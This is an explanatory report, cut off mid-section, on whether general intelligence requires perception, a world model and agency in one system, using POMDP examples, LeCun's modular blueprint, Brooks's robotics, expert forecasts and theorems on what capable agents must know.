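# Does general intelligence require perception, world models and agency in one system?

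## Perception, world models and agency, and the claim that general intelligence needs all three

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about what such a system would need. Many hold that it must combine perception of its surroundings, a learned model that predicts what its actions will do, and the ability to pursue goals by acting. A robot that clears a table relies on something like each of these. It has to find the plates, predict that a tall stack will topple, and keep going until the table is empty.

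The claim that general intelligence needs perception, a world model and agency seems obvious for a robot, but much less so for a program that proves theorems. A system with all three abilities does not need a separate part for each, and it might learn how the world works from books and video without ever handling anything.

Perception turns observations, the partial and noisy signals that reach an agent, into an internal estimate of the world's actual state that the rest of the system can use. These signals need not be visual. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats text as a perceptual channel in its own right for AI, because language models take it in directly.

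A world model is a learned predictor of how the state changes, particularly in response to actions. Usage of the term varies a good deal. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) requires a world model to predict change over time, so an object detector may provide input to a world model but is not one. Another survey, *World Models* (2026), lists sensitivity to actions as one of the features that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor. It adds that a world model has to capture what matters for prediction and control, but need not be a perfect simulator.

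Agency means choosing actions to achieve goals, observing the results and adjusting. It does not require a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) counts a program as an agent if its outputs influence its later inputs.

### The loop that joins them

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of an agent acting on incomplete observations. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses it to describe perception, world models and agency in one framework.

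At time t the world is in a state sₜ, which the agent does not see. The agent receives an observation oₜ, which depends on the state and on chance (a camera may miss a cup behind a jug). The agent's history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), contains every observation o and action a so far. The agent picks its next action aₜ using its policy, π(aₜ | hₜ, g), which gives the probability of each action for that history and a goal g. The world then changes according to the transition rule p(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent receives a new observation, and the process repeats.

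A world model is the agent's learned approximation of the world's transition rule. Because the agent never observes the state s directly, it may instead approximate the rule's observable counterpart, p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation given the history and the action. An agent plans when it compares predicted consequences before acting. A model-based agent uses an explicit world model to plan or to learn, while a model-free agent learns a policy without one. Both aim to maximise expected reward, where reward is a score for progress towards the goal. Zhu represents generality by averaging that expected reward over many environments and tasks.

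In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) split the agent into a state estimator and a policy. The estimator keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state, and the policy maps beliefs to actions. If the belief is computed correctly, giving the policy more detail about the past would not raise the expected reward. To update the belief, the estimator uses the transition rule to account for the effects of the last action, then reweights each state by how probable the new observation is in that state.

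One of their examples is a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third and the other three indistinguishable. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in the three indistinguishable cells, moves east and does not see the goal. It should now give the first cell a probability of 0.10 and the second and fourth 0.45 each. The agent observes only that it is not at the goal, and it lowers the probability of the first cell because it knows what moving east does. Perception of this kind uses a model of how the world changes, so perception and world models are less separate than listing them as distinct components suggests.

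### A cup in one of two cupboards

Suppose a robot must fetch a cup from one of two closed cupboards, and it assigns probability 0.6 to the left one and 0.4 to the right. If it opens the left door first, it finds the cup at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise has to open the right door too, so the expected number of doors it opens is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

The left door has a frosted pane. Looking through it, the robot detects a cup with probability 0.8 if the cup is there and 0.1 if it is not. The robot looks and detects a cup. A true positive had probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and a false positive 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the probability that the cup is in the left cupboard rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. The expected number of doors the robot must open falls to 1.08.

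The robot didn't need the figure of 0.92 to choose which door to open first, because a bare label, "cup on the left", would have sent it to the same door. But it needs a probability to decide whether to look before opening a door. If its belief that the cup is on the left is 0.6, it expects to open 1.4 doors without looking. A negative report would cut that belief to 0.25, so the robot would open the right-hand door first and expect to open 1.25 doors. Averaged over both possible reports, looking first lowers the expected number to 1.16, so the robot should look if a glimpse takes less than about a quarter of the effort of opening a door.

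At a belief of 0.92, a second glimpse would not help the robot choose a door, assuming its errors are independent of those in the first. Even a negative report would lower the belief only to 0.73, so the robot would still open the left door first. A planner that receives only the word "left" in both situations cannot tell them apart. It also cannot weigh conflicting reports. After a positive and then a negative glimpse, a planner using only the latest label would start on the right and open 1.73 doors on average, compared with 1.27 for a planner using the full belief.

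When mistakes are more serious, an agent loses more by knowing only which state is most probable and not how probable it is. In a problem that Kaelbling and colleagues work through, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and gives the correct side with probability 0.85. After one report, the door that seems safer has an 85 per cent chance of hiding the reward, but opening it would still lose 6.5 points on average. An agent that acted only on the most probable state would open it anyway. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by two reports, or by five if listening is correct only 65 per cent of the time.

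Neural networks rarely keep such a list of probabilities. They compress the history into a latent state, a compact list of numbers, which must retain the information that planning needs. Zhu calls a latent state control-sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as one with the whole history. Accurate prediction does not guarantee control-sufficiency, because an encoder that outputs the same constant for every input makes its own next output perfectly predictable but gives a planner no useful information.

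### Forecasting, and predicting the effect of an action

A model can predict what comes next well without helping an agent choose what to do. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classes large video generators such as Sora as passive predictors when used for forecasting, because they continue a clip from its earlier frames alone. The driving model GAIA-1 also takes actions as input.

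The cupboards show the difference. Suppose a log of 100 first openings, by a robot that had no inkling where the cup was, looks like this:

| | Cup found | No cup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened left | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Opened right | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The robot's policy is to open the left door with probability 0.7. A forward model predicts the outcome from the action, giving a 0.6 chance of finding a cup behind the left door (42/70) and 0.4 behind the right (12/30). An inverse model infers the action from the outcome. If the robot found a cup, the probability that it had opened the left door is 0.78 (42/54). A passive predictor ignores the action and forecasts a cup with probability 0.54. This figure matches neither door's probability because it averages over how often this robot opens each door. A robot with other habits would produce a different figure from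 the same cupboards.

All of these numbers come from a single table, and Zhu makes the same point in general form. The joint distribution of the next observation and the action factors in two ways:

p(o′, a | h, g) = π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g)

The first product is the policy times the forward model, and the second is the passive forecast times the inverse model. One network that learned the joint distribution would therefore contain a policy, a forward model and an inverse model without a separate part for any of them. A language model trained on alternating observations and actions does something close to this, because it acts as a policy when it predicts the next action and as a forward model when it predicts the next observation. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which expose dynamics that an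 agent can run forward, from implicit ones, in which predictive knowledge is part of a network's general representations. Zhu cautions that a model that produces plausible sequences may not predict accurately under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

Even a forward model can wrongly predict an action's effects if the log omits why someone acted. Suppose a person who had seen the cup put away steered the robot on some days. In the log, opening the left door would then be followed by finding the cup more often than it would be for a robot choosing on its own. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that predicting from a logged action is the same as predicting the effect of taking that action only when the action carries no information about the world beyond the recorded history.

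The same paper distinguishes both from counterfactual prediction, which also uses the outcome that actually occurred. Before the robot opens a door, it should assign a 0.4 probability to finding the cup behind the right-hand one. After opening the left-hand door and finding nothing, it should conclude that it would certainly have found the cup if it had opened the right-hand door instead.

### The claim in three strengths

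These distinctions give three versions of the claim. The weak version is that a general agent must carry information about how its world responds to actions. That information may be anywhere in the agent, including in the weights of a policy. The middle version adds that the agent must consult a separately trained predictive model. The strong version adds that the agent must learn this model through senses and action in the physical world.

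The tiger problem shows why the weak claim has to be about general agents. Kaelbling and colleagues compress its best policy into a small graph. The agent tracks its current node, does what that node prescribes, and follows the arrow for whatever it hears. It holds no explicit belief and predicts nothing while it runs, yet it acts optimally. The graph still reflects how reliable listening is, because that determines whether the required lead is two reports or five. But if the penalty for meeting the tiger changed, the graph could be wrong. The algorithm that built it had a complete model of the problem, but the graph itself lacks the information needed to work out a better one. Oh points out that a policy learned for one reward has to be learned again for the next, whereas knowledge of the dynamics carries over.

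A proof that no agent can be competent across enough different goals without such knowledge would support the weak claim, and there are theorems of roughly this kind. Finding the knowledge in capable systems that nobody trained to hold it would also support the claim. An agent that handled new goals in altered surroundings, with no trace of the knowledge in its behaviour or internals, would count against it, although a failed search is poor evidence because the searchers may have looked in the wrong place. A fair test has to specify in advance which facts about the world the agent should carry and how accurately. Otherwise, every success could be counted as proof that the agent carried the information, and nothing could refute the claim.

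A matched comparison is the natural way to test the middle claim. Experimenters give two agents the same data and computing power, but give only one a separate predictor. If the agent with the predictor copes better with new goals, and loses that advantage when the experimenters corrupt the predictor, the result supports the claim. It does not prove the claim, because an agent can do better with a part it does not need. A single general agent without a separate predictor would refute the claim. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* distinguishes a world model as a component from world modelling as a training objective. Training a network to predict future frames may improve its representations even if nothing uses the predictions afterwards, and that kind of gain does not support the middle claim.

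*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can predict the consequences of actions or only generates plausible continuations. Testers show the model recorded episodes, then ask for the outcome under altered actions, moved objects, hidden changes and delayed effects. The paper predicts that undivided predictors, which are not built around objects and causes, will handle altered actions of a kind seen in training but do much worse on interventions with new objects. If they match models that are built around objects and causes, using equal compute, the case for the extra structure is overstated. The proposal compares predictors with one another, but testers could put the same queries to a network that has no separate predictor.

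The strong claim rests on the idea, stated in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), that knowledge comes from exploration, manipulation and feedback, not from passive intake of data. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. Those examples show only that agents with bodies can be intelligent. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defends the importance of bodily experience for human concepts but concedes that the evidence does not rule out disembodied general intelligence.

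The strong claim would be better supported if systems trained on text, recordings and simulation stopped improving at physical prediction however much material they received, and hands-on practice then improved them further. A single such system that qualified as AGI without hands-on practice would refute the claim.

This test works only if "physical" is taken literally. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats embodiment as a matter of degree, and on its definition even a simulated learning agent has a little, because events in its environment change its policy. If that were enough, a program that learns to play a video game would meet the requirement, and the requirement would be weak. One can also hold that general intelligence needs a body without holding that it needs a separate world model. Refuting the middle claim would refute the strong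 claim as worded here, but not the hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*.

### What counts as AGI

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definition narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer.

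*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to have the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, scored over ten equally weighted domains. Vision and hearing are two of the ten, so a system with neither could score at most 80 per cent, and planning is among the reasoning skills. An AGI must perceive and plan by definition. The paper leaves out motor skill and touch because the score is meant to measure the mind and not its sensors or actuators. Anyone defending the strong claim under this definition has to argue that no system could pass these mental tests without having learned from physical action.

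Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they include motor control, which they treat as one form of action alongside key presses and tool use. They also allow that a system may not need every sense. They judge a system by what it can accomplish and take no position on how it does so. Under their framework, no design can be necessary by definition, so the middle claim is purely empirical.

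*Physical AI* (2026) gives the most demanding version, "physical AGI", which must solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains, with reliable physical action, about as well as capable people do. Perception and physical agency are part of this definition, but the strong claim remains open because a robot might meet that standard after learning only in simulation and from recordings of people.

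*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that whether to include physical tasks in the definition of general intelligence is a value judgement about which tasks matter. If that is right, no experiment can show which definition is correct, but the meaning of a result still depends on the definition used. Suppose a system passed all of Hendrycks and colleagues' tests without ever having moved an object. It would refute the strong claim under their definition, but under one that includes physical tasks it would do so only if it could perform those tasks too.

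## Arguments from design, and which researchers accept them

Researchers who think that a general agent must consult a separately trained predictive model usually argue from design rather than from experiments. The argument builds on the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. According to Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, it is a tenet of modern cognitive science that people use such models to predict the results of possible actions and to plan in unfamiliar situations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and says that proposing them is about as novel as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics.

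The current argument goes further than Craik's, because it concerns how the model has to be acquired and what it has to be joined to. It has four steps:

1. To act well in situations it has never met, an agent must foresee what its actions will do.
2. Foresight requires a model of how the world responds to actions.
3. The agent must learn that model and keep it current from observations.
4. So perception, the model and the part that chooses actions must be built or trained together.

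Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, defends the first two steps in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that a pure language model has to be trained for every situation it may encounter, and that training always misses a long tail of questions. In his view, an agent with a world model can instead specify a goal and search for actions that achieve it, even in a situation it has never faced.

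These two steps don't establish the middle claim, because foresight might consist of knowledge built into a policy. In that case, they establish only the weak claim. The third step has exceptions, since a chess program plans with rules that a programmer gave it. It holds best in open-ended environments, where nobody knows the rules in enough detail to write them down.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the others. Parts that exchange information need not learn together. A satellite navigator, for example, plans good routes using a map that surveyors made and a positioning signal that contains nothing about roads. A different reason to train parts jointly is that the requirements of planning can then shape what information perception keeps. A vision system trained only to name objects may discard any sign of how heavy a stone is, which a planner would need in order to use the stone as a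 hammer.

### LeCun's blueprint

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) turns the argument into a plan for a machine with six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that LeCun assumes every module is differentiable. A computer can therefore calculate how a small change in a module's input would alter a score, and pass that information back to earlier modules. This lets the machine use a bad result to correct its perception as well as its planning, which is how the design includes the fourth step.

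VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that has to drive in a nail without a hammer. The **configurator** sets up the other modules for the task, so that perception looks for heavy, solid objects. **Perception** estimates the current state, including a stone by the wall. The **world model** fills in what perception missed and predicts future states, such as where the stone will be if the agent picks it up.

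The **cost** module scores each predicted state with a single number, which the agent tries to keep low. LeCun (2022) calls this number "discomfort" in lecture slides from April 2022. The designers fix one part of the cost, and a second part, the critic, learns to predict the fixed part's future value. **Short-term memory** holds past, present and predicted states with their costs, which gives the critic examples to learn from. The **actor** proposes sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors.

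The agent has two ways of running. In its reactive mode, perception feeds a policy that outputs an action immediately, without consulting the world model. In its planning mode, the actor looks for the actions a₀, …, a_T₋₁ that minimise the total predicted cost,

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

and f is the world model.

In a simple example of the search, the stone is 10 cm from the hand and the actor chooses two commands, each of which the model predicts will move the hand by exactly the distance commanded. The cost is the squared distance remaining at the end. The actor starts with 2 cm for each command, so the model predicts a final position of 4 cm and a cost of 36. Lengthening either command would lower the cost at a rate of 12 per centimetre. The actor adds a tenth of that, 1.2 cm, to each command, and the predicted cost falls to about 13. After more rounds, the commands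 settle at 5 cm each.

Suppose the arm is stiff and moves only 0.8 cm for each centimetre commanded. An agent that carried out the whole plan without looking would stop at 8 cm. If it looked after the first command, it would see that the hand was at 4 cm, command the remaining 6 cm, and stop at 8.8 cm. If it also corrected its world model, it would command 7.5 cm instead and reach the stone. This illustrates the third step of the argument, that the agent gains something by updating its estimate of the state and more by also updating its model of what commands do.

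LeCun also proposes training the reactive policy to copy the actions that planning finds, so a practised skill no longer needs planning. An agent in this blueprint therefore needs its world model only for new tasks and for learning.

Researchers have since built much of this, though not in a single system. 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), a Chinese-language article on world models, describes two of the main examples. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learns from video by predicting abstract representations of hidden regions. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then used that model to practise mining diamonds, which takes thousands of actions.

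| Module | Nearest built counterpart | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | V-JEPA 2's video encoder | A lasting record of objects that leave the view |
| World model | V-JEPA 2's action-conditioned predictor; Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft | Proof that it is rich enough for planning in open surroundings |
| Cost | Distance to a goal image in V-JEPA 2; learned reward and value estimates in Dreamer 4 | Built-in drives that would serve any task |
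| Short-term memory | The stretch of recent input that a network can attend to | Retention once input falls outside that stretch |
| Actor | Search over actions in V-JEPA 2; a trained policy in Dreamer 4 | Both modes in one agent across many tasks |
| Configurator | None in either system; people choose the goal | The ability to set its own sub-goals |

The configurator is the largest gap. LeCun's paper leaves open how it would learn to break a hard task into easier ones. Models that predict at several timescales, with coarser levels predicting further ahead, may offer a partial answer. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, released one called H-JEPA in October 2026. According to *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), H-JEPA raised planning success in simulated mazes from 18 to 73 per cent. That is a big improvement in long-range planning,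 but the goal in a maze is already set, so the result doesn't show that a model can choose goals, which is the configurator's job.

### Brooks and the robot that planned too much

The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the first two steps in 1991. He was criticizing an approach to building robots that began with Shakey, a wheeled machine that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the late 1960s. Shakey took a camera image, converted it into a description in logic, searched for a plan that would make a goal statement true, and drove its motors. It was slow, and it worked only in rooms its builders had prepared with plain walls and large painted blocks. If something moved while Shakey was planning, the description could become false.

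Suwandi recounts in *No World Model, No General AI* that Brooks instead held that "the world is its own best model", and that intelligent behaviour could emerge from cycles of perceiving and acting, with no explicit representation of how the world works. His robots ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and each behaviour linked sensors directly to motors. Because the robots kept sensing their surroundings, they didn't have to remember where objects were.

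How well this approach works depends on how much harm mistakes do. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners had no map and covered a floor by bouncing, spiralling and following walls. That was good enough because the worst outcome was usually cleaning a patch twice. In 2015 the company added a camera and a map to its top model so that it could cover a house systematically. This kind of map records where things are but does not predict the effects of actions, so adding it is a stronger argument for giving a robot a state estimate than for giving it a world model.

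Brooks's slogan fails for events that have not happened yet. A robot can check a glass's position by looking at it, but to see whether the glass would break if pushed off the table, it has to push it. An agent that has pushed many glasses could learn to avoid the edge without a separate predictor, and Suwandi observes that such model-free agents have succeeded across many tasks. These agents are evidence against the middle claim but not the weak one, because training exposed them to the consequences of their actions, and their policies may have absorbed the necessary information.

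### Whether large multimodal models already have the parts

Other researchers agree that a general agent must foresee consequences, but deny that anyone has to design the parts and join them. They argue that a large enough network trained on text, images and video acquires a model of the world because the world produced the data. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient by Benjamin Spiegel of Brown University, describes this view and then rejects it. Supporters of the view cite benchmark scores, the tendency of large models to converge on similar internal representations, and the old idea that language mirrors the structure of reality. Video adds to their case. Sminchisescu (2026) notes in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception* that networks trained to generate coherent video appear to learn regularities of motion, persistence and physics without labels.

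The first of Spiegel's two replies is that a text predictor can do well without knowing what its sentences are about. People reject "the fridge is in the apple" because they know the sizes of fridges and apples. A network could reject it by learning a grammatical rule that allows "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse, and could learn a similar rule for every common pair of objects. Spiegel conjectures that language models work this way. The conjecture can be tested with two objects that never appear together in the training text, because knowledge of their sizes would cover the pair but such rules would not.

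The second reply concerns how separately trained networks are connected. Developers often train one network for each kind of input, then map the results into a shared space. Early methods pushed matching items, such as a photograph and its caption, towards the same point in that space. But a photograph has many correct captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction through many different movements, so a single point represents these matches poorly. Newer methods relax this requirement, but Spiegel objects that they still leave the important details to separate decoders, each trained for its own kind of output, so what counts as a "cup" can differ between the decoder that writes about cups and the one that moves a hand.

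This is a good argument against one way of assembling a system, but it is much weaker against a network that learns from all its inputs together from the start. Spiegel in fact recommends a single perception system for text, images and video and a single action system for writing, moving and handling objects. Spiegel also leaves open whether physical knowledge should take the form of a world model or of a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is. Spiegel's position is therefore closer to the strong claim, that physical experience is necessary, than to the middle claim, that a separate predictor is necessary.

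Sminchisescu gives a more practical account of what combining the components well would achieve. Good visual encoders, segmentation tools and video generators now exist, but nothing reliably turns their outputs into a common estimate of the world's state. The answers have to agree with one another, survive gaps in the observations, and change when new evidence arrives, and sharing a network among several tasks is not enough to ensure this. If a model describes a cup as being behind a jug, its depth estimate should put the cup further away, and its estimate of the scene should still include the cup after someone walks past the camera. Two laboratories could run that check and get the same result, but they could not be expected to agree on whether a model understands cups.

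### Coordination as the bottleneck

A system might have every part and still fail because the parts do not work together for long enough. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a broad review of AGI research. In the July 2025 version, they called the limits of language models architectural and held that further scaling could not lead to AGI. In the current abstract, they are more cautious, offering as a working hypothesis that a central bottleneck is coordinating cognitive functions over time. They also name rival explanations of progress: scaling laws, abilities that emerge in larger models, and extra computation at the time of use.

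The table-clearing robot illustrates the hypothesis. It may see, predict and grasp well, yet forget after an interruption which plates it has already stacked. Better vision wouldn't help, because the robot needs memory that keeps track of the task through the interruption, and a way to decide when to look again and when to abandon a plan.

The review's best evidence comes from a combinatorial puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4 per cent of cases when it wrote out one line of reasoning, and 74 per cent when a program called Tree of Thoughts had it propose several partial solutions, evaluate them and backtrack from poor ones. Both conditions used the same model, so the whole gain came from organising its work differently.

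But the rival explanations also fit the result. The search used more computation than the single attempt, which may explain some of the gain. A puzzle with short steps that are easy to check is also an easy test of coordination over time. A better experiment would fix the total computation, vary only how the parts share memory and control, and use tasks long enough for plans to become outdated. If the advantage persisted, coordination would look like a separate bottleneck.

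In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun accepts that a system which generates many candidates and selects among them is doing a form of search, but says that it is no longer a pure language model. The remaining disagreement over language models is about whether the candidates' evaluator has to predict how the world would respond. An evaluator can check a program or a proof directly, but not a plan for carrying a full tray through a crowded kitchen.

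### Who believes what

Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec AI institute Mila consider world models essential. Researchers disagree about how much else is needed. LeCun treats the world model as a crucial component of a larger system. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, argues in the article that 蒋 compiled that a system that could represent the rules by which the world works would be very close to AGI. In the same article, Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that scaling up world models will be enough, because people also reason about causes and other minds, and switch between many models to suit the task.

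Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs emphasizes joining the parts. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the same loop of states, observations and actions as the POMDP, and sorts systems by which of the three they output. Renderers output observations, usually as pixels for people to look at; simulators output states, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on; and planners output actions. World Labs regards all three as projections of one underlying understanding. On this view, a model that truly understood a cup could draw it from any angle, predict what a push would do to it, and plan how to pick it up. World Labs calls reconciling these functions in a single architecture "the defining open problem in world model research today".

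The taxonomy is useful for sorting products, but it makes the middle claim harder to discuss. A planner in this sense can be a policy that maps images to actions without predicting anything. If that counts as a world model, then every capable agent has one and the claim can't be false. World Labs also argues that simulators are the most consequential of the three kinds, and its product Marble is a first step towards one. According to its *Research & Insights* page, the company introduced a new world model, Atlas, at the start of September 2026, announced later that month that it was joining the chipmaker AMD, and released Atlas in November.

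The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a 2023 essay that current AI lacks rich internal models, but she now also worries about the term "world model". 蒋 quotes her as saying that it has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. She argues that it is unclear what such a model should represent, and whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence that people want. Mitchell also thinks that AI lacks metacognition, knowledge of what it does and does not know. Whether a world model would supply this depends on how it is built. Metacognition matters in the tiger problem from the previous section, where an agent can choose well only if it knows how unsure it is.

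Hassabis considers understanding of the physical world a condition for AGI. In June 2026, according to AI科技大本营's *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026), he said that systems improving themselves on code and text alone would not reach AGI, which is one reason DeepMind invests in video models. His proposed test of AGI, however, as described by 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, is to give a system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it can derive the results that Einstein published in 1905. A system could pass this test without ever handling an object. Hassabis may well think that it would still need a good grasp of physical reality to pass, but this is disputed.

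Zhu Jun, who founded the Beijing company Shengshu and is a deputy head of Tsinghua University's AI institute, comes closest to stating the claim this report examines. He says in the 科技日报 article that current abilities are fragmented, and that general intelligence must understand the world, imagine the future and act in one unified loop. He doesn't expect language models or world models to get there alone. He also gives a reason for caution about the fourth step, which is that records of robot actions are scarce compared with internet video, so the video can drown them out in a simple shared network. His company uses an architecture that handles the two kinds of data somewhat separately, so a system that behaves as a unified whole may still need some internal division.

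Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In July 2026 Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. LeCun replied by pointing to robots and cars. Household robots perform poorly, which refutes Wilson's claim if AGI includes what most adults can do with their hands, but not if it means broad competence at cognitive work. LeCun, who considers human intelligence highly specialised, dislikes the term.

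### Surveys, forecasts and track records

The best-known survey on this subject comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that an AAAI panel of 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and ran the survey alongside. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent were academics, 19 per cent worked in companies, and about half were in North America. The survey asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, and 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

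The question covered every current approach, including the world models of the time, although reports often describe the result as a verdict on language models. A respondent could have chosen "very unlikely" because they thought AI needs a body, better memory or an idea that no one has had yet. The sample leans heavily towards universities, while companies train the largest models, and the answers predate everything built since early 2025. AAAI (2025) also found that 75 per cent of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding research back.

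澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that Hassabis's forecast for AGI shortened over the year. In April he thought it very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and in October two to three. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. That definition doesn't require a separate world model, and one large network trained on video could meet his demand that AI understand the physical world.

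Expert opinion is a fair guide to which designs are worth trying, because experts know which ones have already failed, but it is a poor guide to whether a part is necessary. Nobody has built every alternative, and a researcher who can't picture an agent without a world model may just have spent a career building agents with one. Several of the experts also have money at stake. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun raised $1 billion to develop world models. Li and Zhu Jun founded companies that sell them. Firms that profit from large language models have the opposite interest. None of this makes anyone wrong, but it is a reason to check how earlier predictions turned out.

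LeCun's record on language is mixed. He recalls in the 2026 conversation that he had worked on predicting video for at least a decade because he believed a system that could handle video could do everything. Learning by prediction succeeded first with text, which surprised him. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. But he was right that video would be much harder than text and that fluent chatbots would not quickly lead to capable household robots. Martin Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University notes in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that a chatbot still can't pick up a coffee mug.

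People who expected scale to be enough have also been wrong, usually about dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then training ever larger language models, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. The two years ended in April 2026. Six months later Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away, although his forecasts had been shortening all year.

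## Theorems on what a general agent must know about its world

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, an early attempt to prove that a general agent needs a world model. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat.

The proof establishes much less than the slogan. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same action in the same state. The theorem counts that rule as a model, even if it gives the same action in every state. For example, if a basin stays empty in all weather as long as its drain is open,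 a drain jammed open regulates it perfectly, and the theorem would count that drain as a model of the weather.

Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that constant rules like this can be enough for immediate control but fail once a task needs several coordinated steps. Newer theorems therefore assume an agent that can pursue many goals, some of which take many steps.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

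Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what an observer could work out about an environment from a competent agent's choices. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and follows a deterministic policy. This setting is a Markov decision process with no fixed reward.

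A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each requiring a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could achieve. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed with probability at least 0.6.

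Let P be the true probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. The theorem is that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate, P̂, whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), the estimate of P from an agent that always matches the best policy (δ = 0) is off by at most 0.10 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. If δ is 0.5, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.14. Even an agent with a tenth of the best achievable success rate would be enough to estimate P to within 0.10 if it kept up that rate to depth 501.

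The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability. A robot that drops one glass in a hundred could therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing that it ever drops any. Richens and colleagues accept this and conclude that agents with short horizons or frequent failures need only know the more common transitions.

### How a choice reveals a probability

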